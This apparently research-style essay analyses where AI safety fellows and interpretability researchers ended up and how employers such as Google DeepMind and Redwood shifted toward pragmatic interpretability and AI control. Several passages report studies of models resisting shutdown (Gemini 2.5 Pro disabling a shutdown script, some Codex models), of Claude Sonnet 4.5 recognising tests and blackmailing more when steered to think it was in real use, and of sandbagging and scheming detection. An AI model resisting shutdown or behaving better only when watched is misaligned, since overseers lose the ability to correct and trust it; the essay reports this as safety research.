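A better ratio of safety to capabilities researchers may not mean less danger. If safety researchers have to solve certain problems before anyone builds a dangerous system, extra capabilities researchers shorten the time available. Extra safety researchers can't always make up for this, since some research has to happen in sequence. A field with 100 safety researchers for every capabilities researcher could still fail to solve those problems in time. Beating the field's average is also a low standard if the average researcher is making things worse.

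A more specific weakness of Kidd's exchange rate is that he compared fellows with the median capabilities researcher. MATS selects people for their technical ability and introduces them to scientists at frontier labs, so its alumni in capabilities work are unlikely to be working on less dangerous systems such as image generators. Of the three people who told MATS in 2024 that they worked on capabilities, two were involved in pretraining at Anthropic. If each of the 10 in the example speeds up dangerous AI as much as 50 median capabilities researchers would, they count as 500. The 80 safety researchers offset 400 to 800 at Kidd's original rate, so the programme's overall effect could be good or bad. The answer depends more on whether a factor of 50 is reasonable than on whether the true ratio is 8 to 1 or 35 to 1, and nobody seems to have tried to measure that factor.

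People counted on the safety side may also speed up AI. Kidd gave reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as an example of safety work that did so. He told The Cognitive Revolution he was "50-50" on whether it had accelerated AI unnecessarily, and thought someone else would soon have developed it anyway. Interpretability findings can also speed up AI. If a quarter of the 80 safety researchers' effort advanced capabilities, the programme's contribution would be 60 to safety and 30 to capabilities, instead of 80 and 10. That 2-to-1 ratio is still much better than the field's.

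A commenter in the 2026 thread wanted to go further and classify alignment methods as capabilities work if they succeed on current models but would fail on much more powerful ones. On that view, such methods make AI easier to sell without making later, dangerous systems any safer. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this but knew people who did. Accepting it would move much of current safety research to the capabilities side of the ratio. A survey of job titles could not settle whether the view is right.

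The same thread contained an argument about rare, very large effects. Efforts to interest people in the risks of AI arguably helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the contribution of those efforts to capabilities could outweigh everything that ordinary alumni do, and a headcount would miss it. One participant replied that anyone who blames these efforts for the labs must also credit them with the wider movement that takes AI risk seriously. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle which effect is larger.

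Finally, all these ratios show where people ended up, but a programme's effect depends on where they would have gone without it. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. It also thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers. If about 45 of the 446 alumni now work on capabilities, the average over the first eight cohorts is between five and six, so that prediction was too optimistic. MATS may still be right that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway.

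In the example, the same 8 to 1 ratio could reflect very different effects, depending on what the 90 alumni would have done without the fellowship. If 50 would have worked on safety and 25 on capabilities, the programme added 30 people to safety and took 15 away from capabilities. If 75 would have worked on safety and 2 on capabilities, it added 5 to safety and 8 to capabilities. In the second case, the programme would still be worthwhile at Kidd's original rate if those eight people were median capabilities researchers, but it would do far more harm than good if each of them counted as 50.

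## Where named groups of interpretability researchers went

Fellowships have not published outcomes by stream, but mentors' trainee lists and papers' author lists identify people who certainly worked on interpretability. Many of them have a homepage, an employer's profile or recent papers, so their careers can be traced individually. These groups are small and consist largely of people whose early research went well.

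### Neel Nanda's mentees

The largest such group is the people Nanda has mentored. In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host Rob Wiblin put their number at about 50 over four years. He thought seven were doing important work at frontier AI companies and said several held government or regulatory roles. In another interview for 80,000 Hours, he said that potentially hundreds of people now worked on mechanistic interpretability, so Nanda's mentees make up a sizeable part of the field.

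In his August 2025 call for applicants, Nanda described seven alumni, presumably the same seven, more narrowly as doing interpretability research at frontier labs. He added that two alumni led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. On this wording, at least seven of 50 (14%) stayed in interpretability. The count excludes anyone who stayed in the field at a university, start-up or non-profit, and anyone at a frontier lab who had moved to different work, including capabilities. Nanda's two figures cover nine people and don't show where the other 41 went. He was advertising his stream, so he had no reason to mention people who had left.

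MATS has since updated its count of Neel Nanda's fellows but not their outcomes. In autumn 2026, one paragraph of MATS's *Neel Nanda* page gave the number of fellows he had worked with as about 60, and another gave the number of his alumni as about 50. The other 10 or so may still have been on the programme, or one of the paragraphs may be out of date.

Neither number includes the trainees Nanda turns down after his month-long research course. In summer 2025, five of them found other mentors in the same MATS cohort, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their course projects. Some of the five may have begun work on a different research agenda within weeks of finishing an interpretability project.

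Conmy's homepage, *Arthur Conmy*, lists a 2024 workshop paper by Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Joseph Bloom, Conmy and Nanda. The paper used sparse autoencoders to study attention layers. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. Callum McDougall, Conmy, Cody Rushing, Tom McGrath and Nanda wrote an earlier paper on attention heads that stop a model from repeating words.

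Of the six junior researchers on these two papers, Kissane and Bloom went to UK AISI, where they co-wrote *White Box Control at UK AISI* with Taylor and others. Rushing has worked on control with Redwood Research, a non-profit, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. McDougall and Josh Engels, another of Nanda's former fellows, are both lead authors on a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind's interpretability team and collaborators, which Engels summarises on his forum page, *Josh Engels*. Conmy had moved to Anthropic by November 2026.

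Krzyzanowski's current position is less clear. His MATS profile lists him at Poseidon Research, but in the statement below that listing he calls himself an independent researcher focused on mechanistic interpretability. One of the two is probably out of date, and profiles like this are a common source for career data.

All six were working on AI safety when they last appeared in public records, but only McDougall was clearly still on an interpretability team. This is a small sample of successful people, but it fits a pattern in which many of Nanda's mentees stay in AI safety and fewer stay in interpretability.

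### Joseph Bloom's path from circuits to oversight

Bloom studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne, then did independent research on the internals of decision transformers, models that choose actions by treating them as the next item in a sequence. Bloom also maintained TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting the internals of language models, and joined Nanda's stream at MATS in winter 2023-24. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* page, Bloom also wrote SAE Lens, a package for working with sparse autoencoders. Bloom co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for safety research. Up to this point, Bloom's career fits the category "stayed in interpretability".

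Bloom's next job, on the White Box Control team at UK AISI, is harder to classify. The team studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. "White box" means researchers can examine the model's internals. The most sensible coding is that Bloom stayed in interpretability but left its mechanistic branch, as with a circuit researcher who turns to building deception detectors.

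Bloom now heads UK AISI's Model Transparency team. On a forum profile (*Joseph Bloom*), Bloom writes that the team focuses on oversight, including auditing and detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. According to UK AISI's recruitment notice *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the team studies why frontier models are getting harder to oversee. Models can recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning may not reflect how they reach an answer, and new designs may hide more of the process. The team uses white-box methods as well as black-box ones, which look only at a model's behaviour. In May 2026 it published a post on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

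By 2026, Bloom's career was better described as "changed agenda", but there is no obvious point at which Bloom gave up interpretability. Bloom's goal shifted in steps, from understanding models to catching a particular kind of misbehaviour, and then to keeping oversight reliable by any method that works. A study that followed people for three years could therefore record Bloom as having left interpretability, even though a one-year study could easily have recorded Bloom as having stayed.

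Few entrants will have a career like this, partly because Bloom started early. Someone who entered interpretability in 2026 had hundreds of people ahead of them. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people who join a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members, largely regardless of ability. Nanda himself joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but took over the team when its lead stepped down a few months later.

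### The authors of *Interpretability in the Wild*

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John. ML Anthology's page for Kevin Ro Wang lists the paper's five authors.

| Author | Latest work found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Ro Wang | Auditing and lie detection, April 2026 | Changed agenda |
| Alexandre Variengien | AI tools for online communities, since November 2025 | Left, on a strict definition |
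| Arthur Conmy | Training Gemini to be better aligned, June 2026; Anthropic by November 2026 | Changed agenda |
| Buck Shlegeris | AI control at Redwood Research | Changed agenda, but not an entrant |
| Jacob Steinhardt | None found | Not traced |

Three of the five had changed agenda, one had arguably left AI safety and one could not be traced. None of the other four clearly had interpretability as their main job, and none had clearly moved to capabilities work.

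Wang seems to publish now as Rowan Wang. The forum profile *RowanWang* includes a post on lessons from studying the GPT-2 circuit, and later posts on changing a model's beliefs through training, building AI agents that audit other models, and detecting lies. Wang also co-wrote *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment science blog. The researchers trained many copies of a language model, each with a different chosen behaviour, and then trained a single small add-on that made every copy describe the behaviour it had learned. The add-on also worked on models trained in very different ways, and it achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing test.

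Like circuit research, this work is meant to uncover facts about a model that its normal output doesn't reveal. But the add-on gets a model to report on itself, whereas the 2022 team worked out the answer by switching off attention heads. Moving from one to the other is a change of subject under the definition of interpretability used here, though someone who cares mainly about finding out what models have learned might not see it that way.

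Variengien has moved the furthest. According to Variengien's homepage, *Alexandre Variengien*, an internship at Redwood Research in 2022-23 led to a master's thesis on interpretability at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Variengien then co-founded CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and led a project there to test the filters that screen language models' inputs and outputs. From October 2024 to May 2025, Variengien worked at the European Commission, preparing to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models. During a subsequent fellowship, Variengien wrote a science fiction story about a future centred on human connection.

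Until May 2025, Variengien changed agendas within AI safety, moving first to evaluating safeguards and then to governance. Variengien now works on AI tools that help online communities reason and coordinate. That work is harder to classify. It could reduce the risks from AI if better-informed communities make better decisions about the technology, and Variengien might well describe it that way. But it doesn't directly try to stop AI systems from causing harm, so under a strict classification, Variengien would have left AI safety.

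Conmy's publication list traces a change of agenda almost year by year. The early titles are about circuits and ways of finding them automatically. Of the 18 items dated 2024, 11 mention sparse autoencoders in the title. None of the nine dated 2026 do, and several of those concern how models reason or what they learn in training. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* profile from May 2026, Conmy was also one of the core engineers who first added probes to the deployed version of Gemini, Google's main AI model. By June, Conmy was listing interpretability under "previously" and describing the current job as post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) to better align Gemini.

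The CV section of the same homepage still lists Conmy as a research engineer on DeepMind's interpretability team, and Conmy continued to co-author interpretability papers in 2026. Someone who classified researchers by CV or publications would therefore count Conmy as having stayed in interpretability. But Conmy's own description of the job is better evidence of how Conmy spent most of the working week.

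Only the first three authors are likely to have entered AI safety through interpretability. Shlegeris was already helping to run Redwood Research, and Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research questions, in 2016. Two of the three changed agenda. The third, Variengien, either left AI safety or also changed agenda, depending on whether Variengien's current work counts as AI safety. None clearly stayed in interpretability, though Conmy would count as having stayed if judged by papers rather than job description. Three people are too few to establish a rate, but their careers show that writing a celebrated interpretability paper doesn't guarantee a career in the subject.

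The authors are also a favourable sample, since an author list includes only people whose project worked. Redwood ran a residency in the same period, in which Variengien managed a team of 10. One of the residency's projects became a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The residents as a whole would be a fairer group to follow, because Redwood chose them before anyone knew whose research would succeed.

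### The 29 authors of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*

The review that Sharkey and colleagues released in January 2025 has a larger author list. Nine of the 29 authors gave a university as their affiliation and five gave a frontier lab. The other 15 were at non-profits, start-ups and other research groups, including six at Apollo Research, a London AI safety organisation.

The journal version appeared in September 2025 with every author's affiliation unchanged, but some authors may have moved by then. It still placed Bloom at Decode Research, although Nanda had said in August that two of his alumni were leading teams at UK AISI, and Bloom was probably one of them. Papers often list the employer where an author did the work, but Sharkey and colleagues don't do this consistently. They list Jeff Wu under Anthropic, with a note that Wu did the work before joining. The only visible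 hint of a move is that Sharkey's contact address changed from an Apollo account to a personal one.

Other public records contain newer information about eight of the authors.

| Author | Affiliation in both versions | Latest position found | Employer | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | Decode Research | UK AISI | Changed | Changed |
| Arthur Conmy | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Changed | Changed |
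| Stefan Heimersheim | Apollo Research | Google DeepMind | Changed | Unclear |
| Bilal Chughtai | Apollo Research | Co-author with DeepMind's interpretability team | Probably changed | Same |
| Stephen Casper | MIT | MIT | Same | Possibly changed |
| Jack Lindsey | Anthropic | Co-author on Anthropic's alignment science blog | Probably same | Unclear |
| Jesse Hoogland | Timaeus | Timaeus | Same | Same |
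| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Same | Same |

Four of the eight seem to have changed employer within two years, but only two of them clearly changed research agenda. Chughtai's recent papers include one on building probes for Gemini, which counts as interpretability. Heimersheim left Apollo for FAR.AI, then joined Google DeepMind after February 2026, according to FAR.AI's *Stefan Heimersheim* page. At FAR.AI he worked on using interpretability to find which training examples had caused a model's behaviour. His page gives no details of the DeepMind job, so he could still be working on interpretability.

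Researchers can also change subject without changing institutions. In late 2025, the homepage of Stephen Casper, who was finishing a doctorate at MIT, described Casper's work as "technical AI safeguards and governance" and didn't mention interpretability. This may not be a recent change, because a researcher can contribute to a review of interpretability without specialising in it.

Conmy changed both research agenda and employer, in separate steps. In March 2026, while still at Google DeepMind, Conmy gave a lecture on mechanistic interpretability at the University of Cambridge. The change of agenda was visible by June, when Conmy's homepage still listed Google DeepMind as the employer. By November, MATS's *Arthur Conmy* stream page listed Conmy at Anthropic and offered supervision for projects on the internals of reasoning models. Anyone who looked only at the change of employer would misdate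 the agenda change and might misread its cause.

Many researchers were leaving Google DeepMind in this period for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reports that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind. A former DeepMind engineer told Fortune that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab and were then asked to build products. In this market, a move from Google DeepMind to Anthropic is weak evidence of what someone thinks of their old field. Chughtai and Heimersheim also seem to have moved the other way, to DeepMind.

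These records don't contain enough information to code the remaining 21 authors. Three of the eight are also unclear or doubtful, so the number who had changed agenda could be anywhere from 2 to 26 of the 29. The eight are probably not typical of the rest, because MATS publishes profiles of its mentors and alumni, which makes people connected with it easier to find.

Even a complete trace would overstate how many entrants stay. Let *S(t)* be the share of a group of entrants who are still in interpretability in year *t*. A study that follows everyone who entered would estimate *S(2026)*. Following the authors of a 2025 review instead gives something closer to

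*S(2026) / S(2025)*

because people who had already left were much less likely to be invited to write it. Suppose that 100 people entered in 2022, that 40 were still in the field in 2025 and that 30 remained in 2026. Among those 40, retention would be 75%, although only 30% of the original group had stayed. The review also includes established professors, such as Martin Wattenberg, Max Tegmark and David Bau, whose careers reveal little about newcomers.

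The review also cites two 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders whose first authors, Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham, did not co-write the review and now work at Anthropic. Bricken is on its Alignment Science team and is working on getting Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to audit models for misalignment automatically, according to The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken* profile. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Cunningham had shown that probes work well on frontier models, including for detecting requests for help with bioweapons or cybercrime. Bricken has therefore changed research agenda, while Cunningham has stayed in interpretability but moved towards detection.

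### Moves into capabilities work

In these records, no researcher who entered through interpretability clearly went on to capabilities work. One apparent case outside these records is Andy Jones, who co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published by Anthropic in 2021. On a personal homepage, Jones describes moving between projects at Anthropic "as demand dictates", including building much of its early infrastructure for reinforcement learning, leading its work on models that handle more than text, and training its big models.

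Most of that is capabilities work. Jones is an engineer who has worked across the company and counts interpretability among several interests outside the day-to-day job. The paper seems to have been one contribution among many, so it would probably be a mistake to record Jones as an interpretability researcher who moved to capabilities. Large labs often credit engineers on research papers, so their author lists are a poor way to find people who entered through interpretability.

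Conmy's work on Gemini is a more borderline case. Post-training makes a model more useful to customers as well as safer, and it isn't clear from the phrase "to better align Gemini" how much of the work was for each purpose. Nanda thinks usefulness shouldn't count against safety research, because getting models to do what people want is the aim of safety work and is also commercially valuable. His test is whether the work advances safety more than it advances general capabilities. Conmy's job could pass or fail that test, depending on details that aren't public. "Changed agenda" is the more natural coding, because Conmy gives alignment as the purpose.

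The absence of a clear case is only weak evidence that such moves are rare. Later work is recorded above for 17 interpretability researchers, excluding Shlegeris and Jones. If one in ten moved to capabilities work, as MATS's ratio of 8 to 1 implies for its alumni, a random sample of 17 would include nobody who had done so about one time in six (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). This sample is also far from random. These people are easy to find because they still publish safety research, mentor fellows or appear on safety organisations' websites, and someone who joined a pretraining team might do none of those things.

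## What employers hired interpretability researchers to do

Several researchers in these groups switched subjects while staying with the same employer, partly because the employer wanted different work. When the head of a team drops a line of research, the team's members have to work on something else or leave, whatever they think of the old work. On a CV, this kind of switch can look the same as a personal change of mind.

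### How Google DeepMind changed direction

The best-documented example is Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published on 1 December 2025, explains why they gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The change had taken about a year. Nanda's MATS profile dates his growing pessimism about that goal to mid-2024, and a 2025 Google DeepMind job advertisement already described applied interpretability as a departure from the team's usual approach.

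The team also cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error would allow researchers to do. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had learned little from the team's work in the first half of 2024.

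The team made progress when it tried to use sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. The technique was much better at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. For example, it revealed features that separate the people and places a model knows facts about from those it doesn't. The team concluded that this was useful but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into the technique. Even so, it released a new set of sparse autoencoders for outside researchers to use on Google's open model Gemma 3, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

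The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety and picks a proxy task, a test on today's models that should show progress towards it. The team tries the simplest methods first. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything they can test.

In one project, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it still had maths problems to solve. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When researchers told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

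That project wasn't interpretability in the strict sense, as Google DeepMind accepts, because nobody examined Gemini's internals. Its interpretability team used to do work that both examined a model's internals and aimed to explain its behaviour, but now does work that meets either condition. Being on an interpretability team is therefore weaker evidence than it once was that someone stayed in interpretability.

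According to Shah and Farquhar, by July 2026 the team had helped add probes to Gemini's defences against misuse. It was also doing model forensics, which means investigating whether suspicious behaviour, as in the shutdown case, has a malign or innocent cause. A third project used AI agents to compare versions of a model and tell safety researchers what their changes had done.

### Why skill with model internals still counts

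Google DeepMind's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it took the most ethical action when it recognised one.

A team led by Jack Lindsey dealt with part of the problem by steering the model, which means changing its activations while it runs. The researchers took two contrasting prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

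*v = h(test) − h(real)*

The result, *v*, is a direction associated with being tested. They then ran the alignment tests again and subtracted a multiple of *v* from the activations *h* as the model worked:

*h′ = h − αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. When the model was less inclined to think it was being tested, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

This required experience with model internals but very little understanding of them. The researchers didn't work out how Sonnet recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a single pair of prompts. Making the tests more realistic, the obvious alternative, is hard when a model can tell that another model wrote the text. The 8% figure needs some care, because if *v* also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misaligned actions directly. Google DeepMind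 doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it.

The example fits Google DeepMind's case for working with model internals better than its advice to choose a task first. Lindsey's team began by wondering how the model would behave if it believed it was in real use, and noticed that the model then blackmailed people more often in test scenarios. Lindsey uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind thinks this works for his team because the team has excellent judgement and early access to new models, and most researchers can't count on having either.

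The team believes its members have other skills that transfer. They are used to investigating one odd behaviour in depth and weighing competing explanations when nobody knows the right answer. Planning a careful edit to a prompt is also much like planning one to a model's activations. The team is assessing itself, and it admits that other scientists think in the same way, but its assessment suggests that someone who moves from circuits to model forensics need not start as a beginner.

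One reader objected that choosing projects for their expected impact within ten years steers people away from major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though members of its team disagree about how many. It argues that there is already too much of this work because many researchers enjoy it, but is unsure whether too many people are attempting full reverse-engineering.

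The decision also affected researchers outside Google DeepMind. Nanda has mentored at least 50 fellows, and the company's wider safety team advised more than 70 outside research projects in two years. Shah and Farquhar believe the change significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. A new researcher with a mentor on that team could have changed agenda without deciding to, by accepting the next project they were offered.

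### What happened to other teams

Redwood Research had reached a similar conclusion almost three years earlier. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall growing doubts around December 2022, while Redwood was running a training programme in mechanistic interpretability. They had tried and failed to explain, for example, when a model would predict "is" rather than "was". They then listed safety problems that seemed to require access to a model's internals. For many of these, the best first project didn't involve producing an explanation a person could understand.

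In early 2023, Redwood looked for problems where methods that use a model's internals would beat methods that only observe its behaviour. One project tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change what a model does. Simple methods outperformed elaborate ones in that project, and they also did best on Redwood's benchmark for detecting when an AI has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it.

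Redwood's work on control began when Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, asked its researchers what they would do if they had to align powerful AI immediately. Almost every method they could describe clearly was a way to stop a model from causing harm or to catch it trying. Two or three people produced the first control paper in about four months. Shlegeris still thinks interpretability is worth doing, but for different reasons than the ones that first led Redwood to it.

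Other organisations went different ways, and some left few public traces.

| Employer | Earlier interpretability work | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Reverse-engineering, sparse autoencoders | Pragmatic interpretability; safety team hiring in July 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Reverse-engineering, until about early 2023 | AI control |
| Conjecture | Sparse autoencoders | One researcher left to co-found Apollo by May 2023; fate of the team unclear |
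| Apollo Research | Interpretability team, active in July 2024 | At least two of six researchers gone by 2026 |
| OpenAI | An early interpretability effort | At least one founding member now at Goodfire |
| Anthropic | Circuits, sparse autoencoders | Still publishing on sparse autoencoders in June 2026 |
| Goodfire | Founded in 2024 to do interpretability | Raised $150 million in early 2026 and is hiring |

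Lee Sharkey worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, co-founded Apollo and now leads a team at Goodfire that tries to split a model's weights into meaningful parts, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page. He stayed in interpretability through both moves, whereas many people at Google DeepMind left interpretability but kept the same employer.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has six authors from Apollo, who make up Apollo's row. Sharkey and Stefan Heimersheim have left, and Bilal Chughtai probably has too. These departures could mean that Apollo closed its interpretability team, or only that rivals recruited from it. Sharkey and Chughtai, at least, found interpretability work elsewhere.

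Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools and research, says its staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This shows that some people left OpenAI's team, but not whether OpenAI replaced them. Anthropic kept working on methods that Google DeepMind cut back. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new type of sparse autoencoder developed by research fellows. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025). Someone who had spent 2024 training sparse autoencoders could therefore still continue that work, but at fewer places than before.

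### What hiring managers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom AI safety organisations wanted to hire. The resulting report updates MATS's May 2024 report and uses the same three types of researcher. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established agenda. Connectors create new agendas. Amplifiers help others work well by managing projects, coordinating between organisations or turning research into policy.

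Employers mostly wanted iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine work. The author, John Teichman, explained in a comment that connectors had been in less demand because a typical organisation had one, its founder, whose agenda everyone else carried out. Some frontier labs now wanted iterators with exceptional research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing.

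MATS didn't formally check its 2024 predictions, although Teichman thought the three types had held up well. The new report gives impressions from conversations instead of counting answers. It also finds that fellowships are crucial to hiring, a result that favours MATS because it runs a fellowship.

Organisations were mainly short of senior people with time to supervise others. Those that couldn't spare the time to train someone wanted strong evidence that a new employee would manage alone, so they relied most on references from people they knew who had worked with the candidate, ahead of publications, interviews and qualifications. Letters from professors carried little weight because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant.

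A reference from a trusted mentor can help a researcher whose whole record is in interpretability move to an evaluations or control team, because the mentor can describe how fast they work, how well they choose problems and how much help they need. Who supervised the researcher may matter more than the subject of their papers. Someone who learned interpretability without a mentor could therefore struggle to move, even with good publications.

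The kind of interpretability work also matters. A fellow who spent three months improving an existing sparse autoencoder has a record as an iterator, but at least one large employer has cut back on this work, and AI may soon do it. Several employers also said that a three-month project was often too short to show whether someone could work independently. A fellow who devised a new method and found a use for it would have stronger evidence of research taste.

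Experience with large, shared codebases is another likely gap. Employers wanted people who could navigate existing systems and coordinate with other teams, and circuit research on a small model teaches little of either. Frontier labs separate research jobs from implementation jobs, which involve building safety methods into products and go largely to the labs' existing engineers. An interpretability fellow applying from outside therefore has a better chance of a research job, especially if they also have other expertise the lab needs, such as evaluations.

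### What job advertisements ask for

In 2025 Google DeepMind advertised a job in applied interpretability, in a group it described as a subteam of Nanda's, run day to day by Arthur Conmy. The group was meant to use model internals in production, so interpretability experience was directly relevant.

The following year, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* advertisement included interpretability as one tool among many, for investigating suspicious behaviour or dealing with models that recognise tests. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) The preferred qualifications included experience of training large models, which someone who had only analysed finished models would need to acquire.

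The safety team's general call for applicants is less specific. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, say they want initiative, teamwork and commitment to the team's mission of reducing extreme risks. Researchers must also be fairly skilled engineers, but the team mostly cares how productive they are with AI coding agents. It allows these agents in every engineering interview and expects most applicants who refuse to use them to fail. The team asks applicants whose previous jobs don't clearly address extreme risks to explain why they want to work on those risks. These applicants could include people who did interpretability purely as science.

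Demand for research on models' internals could grow again. Google DeepMind has relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, but Farquhar and Shah plan to prepare for models whose reasoning people can no longer follow by reading it. They mention extending interpretability to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. As of autumn 2026, Nanda was still co-writing research on tools that translate a model's activations into text, including a benchmark of 3,356 questions for testing them. UK AISI's Model Transparency team is recruiting people to work on a similar problem.

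### Whether labs want interpretability because it improves models

Some people suspect that AI companies fund interpretability for commercial reasons. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short forum essay from 2024, compares the field to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. A friend explained this spending to the author by pointing out that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The author argues that interpretability could similarly help a lab find inefficiencies in its models and improve its products, while the researchers believe they are working purely on safety.

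As evidence, the essay quotes Hyena's designers, who said that benchmarks from mechanistic interpretability had informed their simpler approach. Hyena replaces the attention heads in language models and needs less computation. The computation attention needs grows with the square of the text's length.

One reader replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway. A paper announcing a new technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good. The same reader thought interpretability was popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, which much of alignment research lacks. Another reader questioned the history, pointing out that less than half of the Apollo programme's budget went on launch vehicles, and that spacecraft were of little use for delivering nuclear weapons.

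A third reader suggested that the influence could be real but spread too thinly to trace. Interpretability may have shaped how many engineers think about neural networks, as a good linear algebra textbook does. Even if that is true, it doesn't help the essay's argument much, because a company gains little advantage from ideas that everyone can read, so these benefits give it little commercial reason to pay for the research.

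The reply most relevant to interpretability entrants was that labs like to train interpretability researchers because they learn to be good machine-learning engineers, labs know how to judge their work, and some will later move to capabilities. Another participant doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind hired for this reason but found it plausible for junior jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team. Neither side produced hiring records. Google DeepMind says that its researchers have considerable freedom and that its safety leaders choose applied interpretability projects for their effect on safety, not for commercial reasons, but it would probably say this even if it weren't true.

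Christopher Potts of Stanford University gave better evidence that interpretability can improve models in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), which defends the field against people who think it can't. He cites a 2013 study in which Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image classifier was responding to and used it to find a more accurate classifier. His other examples include induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. The discovery of these heads helped researchers design better versions of state space models, an alternative to the usual language-model architecture.

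Potts also credits interpretability with improvements in how models keep track of word order, which helped them handle very long texts. This depends on a broad definition of interpretability that includes informal analysis of how networks behave. A narrower definition leaves fewer examples, but still some. These examples undermine the claim that interpretability has never improved a model, but they don't show that labs hire interpretability researchers to improve models.

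Potts was less impressed by the field's contribution to safety and had no clear success to point to. When GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals played a part. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 later that year is a better candidate for a safety success. Potts wanted the field to have more successes in improving models and to diversify away from AI safety. If other researchers take this advice, entrants will find more interpretability jobs that have little to do with safety.

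Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what models learn, and says it has already halved one language model's rate of hallucinations, or made-up claims. Its $150 million funding round valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* illustrates the approach with a model learning from texts in which it solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training teaches it both habits. To separate them, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder and calculate a score for each feature *i*:

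*sᵢ = average over t of aᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))*

Here *t* is a position in the text, *aᵢ(t)* is how active the feature is there and *dᵢ* is its direction in the model's activations. The gradient, *g(t)*, indicates how changes to those activations would affect the training error. The scores show which features the text would alter, so an engineer can try to keep the maths and discard the pirate habit. Deleting the pirate direction fails because the model learns the same habit another way, but Goodfire says other algorithms work.

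Goodfire expects this kind of control to let models learn from fewer examples, which would advance capabilities, and to make them better aligned, which would advance safety. The same researcher may be working on both with the same code.

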